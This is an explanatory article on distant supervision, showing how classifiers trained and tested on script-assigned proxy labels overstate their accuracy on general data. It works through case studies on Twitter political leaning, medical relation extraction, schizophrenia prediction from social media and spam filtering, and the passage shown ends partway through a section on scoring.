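# Distant supervision: how proxy labels overstate a classifier's accuracy on general data

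## Proxy labels, gold labels and generic data

Distant supervision is a machine learning method that trains a classifier on labels assigned by a script, without anyone reading the examples. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort cases into classes, such as sentences that do or do not state a given medical fact, or Twitter users who lean Republican or Democratic. In distant supervision, the labels come from a proxy signal, such as a database match, a hashtag or a line in a profile. Developers often test the finished classifier on held-back data labeled by the same script, but the resulting scores can mislead. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) found that methods with reported accuracies above 90% were barely 65% accurate on users who talk about politics without declaring a side.

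### Labels without annotators

Hand labelling is slow and expensive, and in specialised fields it takes experts. Two standard hand-labelled collections for extracting facts from text, which the US standards institute NIST issued for 2003 and 2004, together contain 16,771 facts. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) instead used 1.8 million facts from a database.

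Distant supervision labels sentences by matching them against a database. *Held-out versus Gold Standard*, by Roller and Stevenson, uses the example of the antidepressant paroxetine and hair loss. If a medical database lists hair loss as a side effect of paroxetine, a script can mark every sentence that names both as stating that relation. In one medical abstract, a sentence reports evidence that the hair loss was a side effect of the paroxetine, so the label is right. Another sentence in the same abstract mentions case reports of hair loss with antidepressants, none of which deals specifically with paroxetine, so the same label is wrong.

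An emoticon can serve as a label for the sentiment of a message, so that a sad face marks the message as negative. Researchers have labelled Usenet posts this way since 2005 and tweets since 2009. The label comes from the person whose mood is being classified, though a sad face can also be a joke. Profiles can provide labels in much the same way. A Twitter user who writes "Republican and loving it!" in a profile has stated their own political affiliation.

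All of these are proxy labels, which a script assigns from a signal that stands in for the property of interest. A gold label comes from careful human or expert judgement of the property itself, and researchers treat it as the truth when they score a classifier. Gold labels take effort to produce. For example, Roller and Stevenson recruited two graduate students in subjects related to medicine and gave them 400 sentences for each of two relations, "may treat" and "may prevent". The students did not see the proxy labels, and they re-examined every sentence they disagreed on. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree), was 0.91 for one relation and 0.94 for the other. One of the two researchers settled the remaining disagreements.

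### From one database to many rules

Distant supervision was in use before it had that name. In 1999 Mark Craven and Johan Kumlien wanted to fill biological databases from research abstracts, and they used what they called "weakly" labelled data to cut the cost of annotation. Bridges, Jones and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *Automatic Labeling for Entity Extraction in Cyber Security*. Each database record held a pair of names and a reference to a publication, and any sentence in that publication's abstract that contained both names became a positive example. The resulting classifier did better than one trained on a smaller hand-annotated set.

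Ten years later Mintz and colleagues did this on a much larger scale with Freebase, a public database of 116 million facts. Their program finds the names of people, places and organisations in Wikipedia sentences. Where Freebase links two names in a sentence, the program records features of that sentence, such as the words between the names and the grammatical path joining them, and labels the features with the relation. A logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each feature. Freebase lists Richmond as part of Virginia, so the phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" is a useful training example. It also lists Nantes as part of France, but a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France is of very little use. Mintz and colleagues expected sentences like that and relied on the volume of data to outweigh them, combining the features from every sentence about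 a pair into one prediction. The system extracted 10,000 facts, of which 67.6% were correct.

The next step was to combine several imperfect signals. A labelling function is a rule or small program that assigns a proxy label or abstains. *Data Programming* (2016) asked users to write a set of such functions, and treated a traditional database match as one function among others. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) traces the approach back to distant supervision, which it describes as a single heuristic whose labels people assumed to be free of noise, although Mintz and colleagues had called their own features noisy. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) illustrates labelling functions with a spam filter. One function labels an email "spam" if it contains a link or a request for money, another labels it "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contact list, and neither works well alone. Snorkel,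 a popular system for combining labelling functions, estimates the accuracy of each one purely from how often the functions agree and disagree, and turns their votes into a probability for each label. But if two functions make the same mistake for the same reason, their agreement looks like evidence that both are right, unless the model accounts for the connection between them.

More recently the labeller has often been a language model. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) uses one to label tweets and trains a smaller classifier on those labels. It cites earlier findings that ChatGPT matched or beat paid crowd workers on several labelling tasks. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), however, reviews research in which small changes to the prompt changed the labels, and models relied on surface cues when judging hate speech and sarcasm.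 *DALL* (2026) cites a comparison in which small models overtook GPT-3.5 after a little expert labelling, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the result may not hold for current models. For matching software vulnerabilities to attack techniques, *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) treats it as an open question whether labels from a language model improve a classifier or add more noise than coverage.

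A language model's label is still a proxy label, since no person has judged the case. Unlike database matching, though, a model can label any text, including text about drugs the database does not list.

In the literature, all of this falls under "weak supervision", a term that also covers semi-supervised learning and is sometimes used as a synonym for it. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) uses the term for training with incomplete, inexact or inaccurate supervision. In semi-supervised learning, the supervision is incomplete because only a few examples have true labels, and the algorithm also learns from the unlabelled ones. In distant supervision, it is mostly inaccurate because the training examples have labels but any of them may be wrong.

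In self-training, a classifier trained on a few true labels then labels more examples, adds its most confident answers to the training set and trains again. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2020) calls those answers proxy labels too, which blurs the boundary between semi-supervised learning and distant supervision. But the answers come from the classifier itself, not from an outside signal. The difference matters for testing, because a semi-supervised project has at least a few true labels and can set some aside, while a distantly supervised project may have none.

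### What changes between the test and the use

A proxy can rarely label every case, because most databases are incomplete, many messages contain no emoticon, and many profiles mention no party. The cases it can label are the proxy-selected data, and they make up both the training set and the usual test set. Generic data are a sample of all the cases on which people will use the classifier, whether or not the proxy can label them.

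So two things change when a classifier goes into use. The labels change from proxy to gold: the test counts agreement with the emoticon, while the user wants to know the sentiment. The cases change from proxy-selected to generic, from messages with emoticons to messages of every sort. The proxy test score is the score on held-out proxy-selected data, counted against proxy labels. Generic accuracy is accuracy on generic data, counted against gold labels. The difference between them is the accuracy gap:

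accuracy gap = proxy test score − generic accuracy

A classifier that scores 92% on the usual test and 75% in general use has a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap is negative when the test understates the classifier's accuracy in general use.

Generic data with gold labels are hard to obtain, because cases without an obvious signal are often hard for people to judge too. Cohen and Ruths began with 10,000 random Twitter users who declared no party and ended with 262 who met their conditions for a confident label. They conceded that many users, perhaps most, never express a political view. Even a careful estimate of generic accuracy may therefore leave out the hardest cases.

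### Wrong labels

Label noise is disagreement between proxy labels and gold labels on the same cases, and it varies widely. When Roller and Stevenson compared proxy and gold labels, about 40% differed for each relation. Bridges and colleagues used a script to label terms such as software names and version numbers in descriptions of security flaws, then checked a random sample by hand. In text from the US National Vulnerability Database, 99% of the script's labels were correct, though it missed about 22% of the items it should have labelled. Much of the contrast comes from how closely the source of the labels matches the text. Each security description belonged to the same database record that supplied its labels, whereas Roller and Stevenson's script looked for drug and disease pairs across roughly a million medical abstracts.

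The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. Nodet and colleagues classify faulty labels by what the probability of a fault, ρ, depends on.

Random noise has the same ρ for every case. A software bug that flips one label in twenty, regardless of content, would produce it.

Class-dependent noise has one rate for each class, ρ_y. In Roller and Stevenson's sample for "may treat", 94 of the 200 proxy positives (47%) and 67 of the 200 proxy negatives (34%) were wrong. When the same sentences are grouped by gold label, the rates are almost equal, with 41% of the true negatives and 39% of the true positives carrying the wrong proxy label. These two rates depend on the sample's design, which called for equal numbers of proxy positives and proxy negatives. If the sample had held two proxy negatives for every proxy positive, with the same reliability within each group, 26% of the true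 negatives and 56% of the true positives would have been mislabeled. A claim about class-dependent noise therefore needs to state whether proxy or gold labels define the classes and how the sample was drawn.

Case-dependent noise, ρ(x, y), depends on the content of the case, x, as well as its class, y. A script that searches Twitter profiles for party words will match "Can't stand liberals!" and label the user a liberal. Cohen and Ruths inspected their candidate users by hand to remove such cases.

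Case-dependent noise is especially troublesome because a classifier can learn it. If the script labels profiles that scorn liberals as liberal, a classifier trained on those labels may treat any mention of liberals as a sign that the profile's owner is liberal. The proxy and the classifier then get the same case wrong, and a test against proxy labels counts this shared error as a success.

### Different cases

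Shift is any difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it is later applied to. It can occur even when every label is correct.

The distribution of inputs, p(x), may differ. In Cohen and Ruths's data, nearly all of the politicians' tweets were political, but politics did not dominate the tweets of ordinary users who named a party in their profiles. Input shift also exposes shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the collected data but not in general. For example, if a script labels news articles as reliable or unreliable according to their publisher, a classifier can score well by recognising each publisher's house style, which does not help it classify articles from publishers absent from its training data.

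The class share, which is the fraction of cases that belong to a class, may differ. Wang and colleagues call this fraction, p(y), the class prior. To save computing time, Mintz and colleagues trained on a random 1% of the pairs of names that Freebase did not link. In their test text, 98.7% of pairs had none of the 102 relations under study.

The proxy and gold labels may also differ in meaning, so that the same input deserves a different answer and p(y|x) changes. A "may treat" entry in a database concerns a drug and a disease, whereas Roller and Stevenson's annotators judged individual sentences and marked a sentence positive only if it clearly indicated that the drug worked. One of their examples, which announces a pilot study of the drug voriconazole against a fungal disease, has a negative gold label regardless of how well the drug turns out to work. Distant supervision would mislabel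 sentences like this one even if every database entry were correct.

### The scores

Five measures recur in this literature. For a task with a positive and a negative class:

- Accuracy is the fraction of all cases that the classifier gets right.
- Precision is the fraction of the cases it marks positive that really are positive.
- Recall is the fraction of the positive cases that it finds.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either one is low.
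- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms, equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score from the classifier than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Each metric is computed against a set of labels treated as correct, so each has a proxy version and a gold version. The metrics also respond differently to a change in class share. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of related pairs and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones. On a test set with 1,000 pairs of each kind, it correctly flags 900 pairs and raises 50 false alarms, for a precision of 95% and an accuracy of 92.5%. On 100,000 pairs of which 1.3% are related, the share in Mintz and colleagues' test text, it finds 1,170 of the 1,300 related pairs and raises 4,935 false alarms. Precision drops to 19%, while recall stays at 90% and AUC does not change. Accuracy rises to 94.9%,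 although a program that labeled every pair unrelated would reach 98.7%.

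## Choosing a proxy: which cases it selects and which it leaves out

A proxy selects cases as well as labelling them, so it pays to examine its trigger, the signal that sets it off, before training anything. Researchers can ask four questions:

- Who or what triggers the proxy?
- Which cases have the property without triggering it?
- Which cases trigger it without having the property?
- Does the trigger stay visible in the input that the classifier reads?

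For emoticons, profiles and database matches, the answers look like this:

| Proxy | What triggers it | Property without trigger | Trigger without property | Trigger visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad face, for a negative message | Writers who add the emoticon | Complaints in plain words | Jokes | Yes, unless a script deletes it |
| Party word in a Twitter profile, for party | People who make politics part of how they present themselves | Supporters who keep it to themselves | "Can't stand liberals!" | Not if the classifier reads only tweets, unless the tweets repeat it |
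| Database match, for a drug's side effect | Sentences that name the drug and the effect | Side effects missing from the database | Sentences that name both without linking them | Yes, both names are in the sentence |

Reading a sample of the labelled cases shows how many of them lack the property, but not how many cases the proxy missed, because those never entered the data. The missed cases may be the large majority. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of people clearly state a political preference online. A script that labelled all of them correctly would still leave out more than 95% of the population.

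Cases that the proxy misses can also enter the data labelled as negative. Many triggers mark only positive cases, so researchers have to find negative ones elsewhere. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, 2023) reviewed 164 papers that predict mental health from tweets. Some took their negative cases from a random sample of tweets, some searched for a phrase such as "today is my birthday", and some used everyone the original search had not marked as ill. None of these methods excludes people who have the disorder but have not mentioned it. This matters little for a rare illness but more for a common one such as depression.

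### Politicians, partisans and ordinary users

Cohen and Ruths measured how much the choice of people matters by collecting the 1,000 most recent tweets from each member of three groups of American Twitter users. The politicians were 397 governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives. Earlier researchers had used lists of self-declared Republicans and Democrats, and most of the accounts on such lists belonged to politicians. The self-declared partisans were 1,837 people who named a party or an ideology in their profiles. The ordinary users were 262 people who talked about politics but did not declare a side.

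The ordinary users took the most work. The 10,000 candidates had no party names or partisan hashtags in their profiles, so someone had to infer each person's party from their tweets, and 1,000 tweets per person was too much to ask of crowd workers. To pick out a few political tweets for each person, the researchers turned to the politicians' hashtags. They kept every hashtag that politicians had used more than 50 times and calculated how unevenly the parties used it:

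d(h) = |C_D(h) − C_R(h)|

Here C_D(h) and C_R(h) are the numbers of times that Democrats and Republicans used hashtag h. A hashtag with a difference of about 75 or more counted as partisan, and the rest counted as neutral. For each ordinary user, the researchers took up to ten tweets that contained a neutral hashtag, and they dropped anyone who had none. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, then read the tweets of each of 1,500 users and chose Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user entered the final set if at least three of the five agreed on a party. (The article's text puts the final number at 327, but its table of datasets lists 262.)

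Partisan hashtags would have spoiled the test by selecting people who repeat one party's slogans, because each person's tweets would have contained a keyword that indicated the correct label. Neutral hashtags select people who discuss politics without favouring those who are easy to classify.

Cohen and Ruths trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on features such as each user's words, hashtags and mentions of other accounts. They scored it by ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part had been the test set.

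| Group | Users | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger party | Tweets using the most partisan quarter of hashtags | Overlap between the two parties' topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% | 44% | 37% |
| Self-declared partisans | 1,837 | 84% | 53% | 32% | 48% |
| Ordinary users | 262 | 68% | 60% | 24% | 61% |

The classifier beat guessing by 40 points on politicians but by only 8 on ordinary users. The last two columns suggest this is because ordinary users did not favor partisan hashtags, and ordinary Republicans and Democrats wrote about much the same topics. The most partisan quarter of hashtags appeared in 24% of ordinary users' tweets, close to the 25% expected if people had no preference among hashtags.

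The researchers trained a separate classifier for each group, so the fall from 91% to 68% measures how much harder ordinary users are to classify, even for a classifier trained on them. It is not an accuracy gap, because it does not measure how badly a classifier trained on politicians performs on everyone else. The amount of training data probably explains little of the fall, since the politicians' set was only 50% larger than the ordinary users' set. The labels may explain some of it. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues object that crowd workers' guesses about a stranger's politics may be wrong, and each wrong guess in the test set can make a correct prediction count as an error.

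### Moving a classifier to other people

To find an accuracy gap, researchers have to train a classifier on one group and test it on another. Cohen and Ruths did this too, but their results are ambiguous because they did not label whether the rows or the columns of their accuracy table are the training sets. If the rows are, a classifier trained on politicians scored 66% on ordinary users and one trained on self-declared partisans scored 69%. Both figures are close to the 68% of a classifier trained on ordinary users, so almost all of the drop from the classifiers' accuracy on their own groups would be because ordinary users are harder to classify. If the columns are the training sets, the scores were 54% and 57%, below the 60% that comes from always guessing the larger party.

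In the table, a classifier trained on self-declared partisans has a gap of either 15 points (84 − 69) or 27 points (84 − 57), and the article's text does not settle which is right. The text reports that the politician-trained classifier is 11% accurate on ordinary users and describes the transferred classifiers as much worse than random guessing, which would score about 50%. But no figure in the table is lower than 54%. The study is good evidence that the gap exists, but it does not reliably show how large the gap is.

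How much of that difference reaches generic data depends on how many people trigger the proxy. Let c be the share of generic cases that do, a_in the classifier's accuracy on those cases and a_out its accuracy on the rest. If all the proxy labels are correct, then:

generic accuracy = c × a_in + (1 − c) × a_out

accuracy gap = (1 − c) × (a_in − a_out)

With c at 5% and accuracies of 84% and 69%, the gap is about 14 points. If half of all users declared a party, it would be 7.5 points. This calculation favors the classifier because it assumes that everyone who declares no party resembles the 262 ordinary users, who at least tweeted about politics.

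A later study, *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023), found much smaller losses. The researchers collected tweets from around the 2020 US election, trained classifiers on politicians and tested them on members of the public. Classifiers that used retweets, followers or the accounts a user follows were more than 95% accurate, but one that used mentions of other accounts was only 58% accurate, and one that used quoted tweets was 68% accurate. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that quotes are a confusing signal of party because politicians often quote their opponents to rebut them.

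But the members of the public in Pelrine and colleagues' study all had words such as "conservative", "democrat" or "trump" in their profiles. They resemble Cohen and Ruths's self-declared partisans more than the ordinary users, so the result does not show that the problem has gone away. Another comparison in the same study suggests that it remains. A method published by Barberá in 2015 infers users' politics from the accounts they follow. It scored 96% on Pelrine and colleagues' sample, which included only people who had party words in their profiles and every type of interaction under study. It had scored 78% in its original test, on about 42,000 users whose party registration was on record. The two tests differ in date and other details, but Pelrine and colleagues attribute the lower score to a harder task with few restrictions on who was included.

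### Different triggers, different people

Two proxies for the same property can select different populations. *Classification without (Proper) Representation* (Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens, 2022) compared three proxies for political leaning on Reddit. The first was "flair", a tag such as "Reagan Republican" that some communities let users display beside their names. The others were self-declarations in comments, such as "I only vote Republican", and participation in partisan communities. Fewer than half of the users with flair also participated in the partisan communities, and the same was true of users who declared their leaning in comments.

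Which side was in the majority depended on the proxy. Conservatives made up 74% of the 16,451 users with flair, 41% of the 30,503 who declared themselves in comments and 65% of the 526,875 whom the researchers identified by community. An estimate of the share of conservatives among Reddit's users based on any one of these groups would partly reflect which signal each side prefers.

Alkiek and colleagues then trained a language model on users' comments, one proxy at a time. Trained on users with flair, the model reached an AUC of 0.71 on other users with flair but only 0.55 on users identified by community. Trained on community users, it reached 0.67 on users with flair and 0.60 on other community users. Users with flair were the easiest to classify whichever group the model was trained on, so testing on them alone would overstate how well it works on the others.

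The best model reached 0.60 across all three groups combined. Even that figure covers only people who had given some political signal, 92% of whom came from the community proxy. Reddit users without a signal had also been active for longer, 94 months on average compared with 46 for the political users.

### When the best-looking proxy does worst

Most self-declared Republicans are at least Republicans. Other proxies select many people who do not have the property at all. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three proxies for schizophrenia against clinical diagnoses. All three came from earlier research and used Twitter:

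- **Following a support account.** The researchers took 861 followers of @sardaa, the account of an American organisation that supports people with schizophrenia and their carers, and counted all of them as having the illness.
- **Self-report.** They searched for phrases in which people said they had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, removed irrelevant matches by hand, and kept 412 people.
- **Clinician-checked self-report.** Two psychiatrists read the self-report posts of 635 people, along with the ten posts before and the ten after. They judged 153 of the reports (24%) to be genuine.

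For each proxy, Ernala and colleagues drew a comparison group from random Twitter users with similar numbers of posts, followers and followed accounts. They trained a classifier on common words and short phrases, plus measures of emotion, thought and writing style.

The gold labels came from a separate clinical study of 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed through structured interviews and 55 healthy people who had passed a psychiatric screening. All had shared their social media archives. The researchers set aside 20 patients and 9 healthy people as a test set and trained a fourth classifier on the rest.

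| Source of training labels | People labelled ill / not ill | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the clinical test set | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the support account | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Clinician-checked self-report | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

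The follower proxy scored highest in cross-validation and lowest on the clinical test. Its clinical AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, and means that a random patient got a higher score than a random healthy person only one time in five. The classifier had learned a real pattern, but that pattern was reversed among the people in the clinical test.

Besides patients, the followers of a support account are likely to include carers, mental health professionals and charities. The classifier learned to associate schizophrenia with "mental health", "illness", "stigma" and "help", and to count "I'm" and swear words as evidence against it. This pattern fits people who campaign about mental health or work in it, and they are easy to tell apart from random Twitter users. So the 0.95 accurately measured how well the classifier could recognise the account's followers. The patients in the clinical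 study, however, seldom wrote about mental health. The classifier marked one patient who swore a great deal as healthy, and it flagged a healthy person whose posts included a joking remark about being mentally ill.

Self-reports select people who discuss their illness in public. The psychiatrists could remove false reports from the training data, but they could not add patients who never post about their diagnosis. In the clinician-checked group, the classifier treated words such as "alone", "cry" and "sorry" as signs of schizophrenia. It missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies, and it flagged eight of the nine healthy people, one of whom often used words like "creepy" and "hell" in casual conversation.

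The three proxy classifiers were right 21%, 48% and 55% of the time, all worse than the 69% that a program would have scored by calling all 29 people patients.

The test set had only 29 people, so by a standard approximation each AUC has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.23 on either side. Even so, the follower classifier's 0.20 is clearly below chance, and the patient-trained classifier's 0.82 is clearly above it. The other two scores, 0.38 and 0.51, cannot be distinguished from each other or from chance, so the study gives only weak evidence that the psychiatrists' checks helped. The researchers could have narrowed the margins for the three proxy classifiers by also testing them on all 143 people, since none of the three had trained on the clinical data.

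A larger problem is that the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues combined the two platforms after finding that their language was similar, with a cosine similarity (a measure on which 1 means identical direction) of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people. These figures are weak support for combining them, because in a related calculation the researchers treated the support account's followers, with a similarity of 0.91 to the patients, as the most distant of the three proxies. Some of the fall in scores may therefore come from the change of platform. That change did not affect the patient-trained classifier, because its training and test data came from the same study.

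The clinical test set is also unrepresentative of Twitter users in general. More than two-thirds of the people in it were patients, all aged 15 to 35 when they joined the study and all under treatment in one group of hospitals. It measures whether the classifiers can tell such patients from healthy volunteers, which is easier than finding the few people with schizophrenia among all Twitter users.

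### How common these proxies are, and whether newer models help

Di Cara reviewed 164 papers published between 2013 and 2021, which described 119 separate datasets in enough detail to assess. Only 16 of these datasets had information about people's mental health from outside the collected posts, such as answers to a standard questionnaire. Keywords supplied the labels for 51 datasets. Self-disclosure, which did badly in Ernala and colleagues' test, supplied them for 29. Only two relied on following or interacting with an account, the proxy that did worst in that test.

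Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, criticise studies that infer a diagnosis from membership of a depression forum or from a post that says "I have depression". They add that even people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with the results of a structured clinical interview. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, faults the field for relying on behavioural proxies and for being eager to scale up. De Choudhury was one of Ernala's co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation of the 2019 result.

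Ernala and colleagues used simple classifiers that counted words. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 35,556 social media posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The AUC was about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection. The three models whose earlier training had not included the Reddit test data scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets, both from other collections.

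The fall is large, but the test labels were proxies too. The Reddit and Twitter collections recorded emotions, not diagnoses, and Pall and Yadav converted sadness to depression, fear to anxiety and anger to stress. A sad tweet is not a sign of clinical depression, so a model could be marked wrong for not labelling it as depression. Pall and Yadav also tried other conversions, including a simple split between normal and everything else, and the AUC still fell by 30% to 39%. Confusion between categories such as anxiety and stress is therefore not the main cause, but the mismatch between emotions and diagnoses could still be, because every conversion treats negative emotion as a disorder.

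Length may also have contributed. The training posts averaged 118 words, compared with 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets.

The study shows that transformers can lose most of their apparent skill when the source of the posts and the meaning of the labels change together. The models were small, with 82 to 125 million parameters, and from a generation that began in 2018. Pall and Yadav did not test a current large language model, and they had no clinically diagnosed people in their evaluation. It is not yet known whether newer models would do better on Ernala and colleagues' patients.

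### Triggers left in the text

The last question on the checklist is whether the trigger remains in the input during training. If it does, the classifier can reproduce the proxy labels by detecting the trigger. It will then score very well on the proxy test set but will have learned very little about the property.

Mental health researchers may often leave the search terms they used for labelling in the training text. In Di Cara's review, 80 of the 119 datasets used search terms to find positive cases, and the papers did not make clear whether the researchers then removed those terms. One rule in the review labelled users as depressed if they wrote "depress" more than five times in two weeks. A classifier that counted the same string could match those labels almost perfectly, but it would miss every depressed person who never used the word.

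The trigger can also affect which negative cases are selected. Ernala and colleagues excluded from their comparison groups anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. Everyone in the self-report group had mentioned it at least once, so the word alone could have separated the two groups. It probably did not, since a classifier that relied on it should have scored well above 0.80 in cross-validation. The classifier used only the most frequent words and phrases, and a word that some people mentioned only once in thousands of posts may have had little effect.

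Researchers can deal with a visible trigger by deleting it, as Alkiek and colleagues did when they removed comments that openly stated a political affiliation, or by taking the labels from one source and the input from another. Pelrine and colleagues labelled most of their users from profiles but classified them by their tweets and connections. Their profile classifier was 96% accurate on people with party words in their profiles, but they warned that it would not work well on people without those words.

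Deleting the trigger is less reliable than separation, because related words often remain. Someone who has posted about a diagnosis may also post about medication, appointments and stigma. Training the classifier once with the trigger and once without it shows how much of the score depends on the trigger, but not how much depends on the related words.

Neither method changes who is in the data. Pelrine and colleagues' classifiers had no access to the profiles, but everyone in the training data had put a party word in their profile.

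### Checking a proxy before training

Some of these problems take little work to find. Reading 100 triggered cases gives a rough estimate of how many lack the property. If only 24% of the self-reports in a collection were genuine, as the psychiatrists judged in their sample of 635, a random sample of 100 would usually give an estimate between 16% and 32%.

Finding the cases that a proxy misses is harder because researchers need another way to establish who has the property. Shani and Stade recommend comparing the proxy with an established clinical measure, even if only for a subsample of the participants. This comparison can reveal missed cases only if the subsample includes people the proxy did not select. To establish people's political views, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues recruited 3,938 Twitter users through a survey company, paid them $3 each and asked them to place themselves on a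 seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. The sample included moderates and people who never mention a party online, but it was limited to people willing to take a survey and share their account name.

Another option is to combine several proxies. Ernala and colleagues suggest that complementary proxies could cover a wider range of people, but they did not test the idea. The limited overlap among the three Reddit groups supports it, because each proxy selected many users that the others did not. But all three select only people who do something political in public, so combining them would still leave out everyone who never does.

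## Scoring against proxy labels: when errors raise or lower the result

When a classifier makes the same mistake as a proxy label, the mistake is counted as correct and raises the test score. Wrong proxy labels can also lower the score, because a classifier that gets such a case right is marked wrong. To see which effect is larger, researchers can score the classifier on the same test cases with proxy labels and then with gold labels. Any difference between the scores then comes from label noise, not from the choice of cases.

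### Why shared errors decide the direction

For a task with two classes, let e be the fraction of cases that the classifier gets wrong, n the fraction that the proxy gets wrong, and c the fraction that both get wrong. Gold labels define what counts as wrong. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

| | Proxy right | Proxy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 1 − e − n + c (they agree) | n − c (they disagree) |
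| Classifier wrong | e − c (they disagree) | c (they agree) |

When both are wrong they agree, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. The proxy test score is the sum of the two groups in which they agree:

proxy test score = 1 − e − n + 2c

The classifier's true accuracy on the same cases is 1 − e, so:

proxy test score − true accuracy = 2c − n

The score is too high exactly when the classifier repeats more than half of the proxy's errors (c > n/2). Suppose that in 1,000 cases the proxy is wrong on 200 and the classifier is wrong on 150, so the classifier's true accuracy is 85%. Against the proxy, it scores 75% if they share 50 errors and 91% if they share 130.

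If the classifier and the proxy make errors independently, c equals e × n and the difference becomes −n(1 − 2e). This is negative for any classifier that is right more than half the time, so the score understates its accuracy. In the example, the score would be 71%. If the classifier instead repeats every one of the proxy's errors, c equals n and the score is too high by n. A classifier that reproduced all the proxy's labels would score 100% however many of them were wrong.

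Whether a distantly supervised classifier's predictions are closer to the true labels or the proxy labels depends on the kind of noise. A classifier cannot predict random errors on cases it has not seen, so random noise in the test labels lowers its score. Case-dependent noise can raise the score, because the classifier can learn the pattern of errors in training, and the script that labeled the training data repeats that pattern in the test labels.

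A very accurate classifier cannot be overrated by much, because it cannot share more errors with the labels than it makes. If its error rate e is less than half the labels' error rate n, its score is always too low. Email spam filters can be in this position. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) put the error rate of the best filters at about 0.5% on carefully labelled email, while people asked to sort messages got 3% to 7% wrong. They calculated that a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% would have an apparent error rate between 5.5% and 6.5% when scored against labels that are 6% wrong. A filter with twice as many true errors would have an apparent error rate between 5% and 7%, so it could score better than the more accurate filter.

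With more than two classes, the classifier and the proxy can both be wrong and still disagree. If s is the fraction of cases on which they give the same wrong answer, the difference becomes c + s − n. Being wrong on the same cases as the proxy therefore adds less to the difference, unless the classifier also picks the same wrong class.

These formulas can correct a score only with estimates of n and c, which usually require gold labels or an assumption about how the errors relate.

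### Recall and F1 follow different arithmetic

The 2c − n rule applies to accuracy. Label noise can shift other measures in a different direction and make them depend on the class share when they otherwise would not.

The earlier classifier finds 90% of related pairs and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones. When it is tested against a proxy that mislabels a random 5% of each class, its measured recall depends on how common related pairs are. If half of the pairs are related, measured recall is 86%, close to the true 90%. If only 1.3% are related, most of the proxy's positive labels are wrong, because 5% of the many unrelated pairs is more than 95% of the few related ones. The classifier correctly rejects nearly all of these mislabeled pairs, so its measured recall falls to 22%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, used simulations to show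 the same dependence for several common measures, and also found that a worthless classifier could score high on one of them, the Matthews correlation coefficient.

When a test shares errors with the reference it is scored against, its measured recall can be too high while its measured accuracy is still too low. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) gives an invented example in which 20% of people have a disease. The reference test finds only half of them but never misdiagnoses a healthy person, and a new test finds 80% of them. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's recall measured against the reference is 80%, which is correct. If they tend to find the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, measured recall rises to 96%. The published figures imply that the new test's true accuracy is 88% and that its measured accuracy in the correlated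 case is about 85%. Measured recall is 16 points too high because it includes only patients the reference test found, whom the new test is also more likely to find. Measured accuracy is too low because the new test also finds most of the patients the reference test missed, and each of them counts as a false alarm.

### Two medical relations, scored both ways

Roller and Stevenson could measure the effect directly because their 400 sentences per relation had both kinds of label. For "may treat", 40.25% of the proxy labels were wrong. For "may prevent", their table shows 115 false positives and 54 false negatives, or 169 errors (42.25%). The text gives 39.75%, apparently by mistake.

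With this much noise, even a classifier that labelled every sentence correctly would score poorly against the proxy labels. Roller and Stevenson calculated that its F1 would be 0.57 for "may treat" and 0.50 for "may prevent". F1 does not change if the predictions and the reference labels are swapped, so a classifier that copied the proxy labels exactly would get these same scores against the gold labels, despite scoring 1.0 against the proxy labels.

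They then trained a real system, MultiR, on 2,000 to 16,000 proxy-labelled examples and scored it against both sets of labels. These scores are based on drug-disease pairs, while the figures for the perfect classifier are based on sentences, so the two are not directly comparable.

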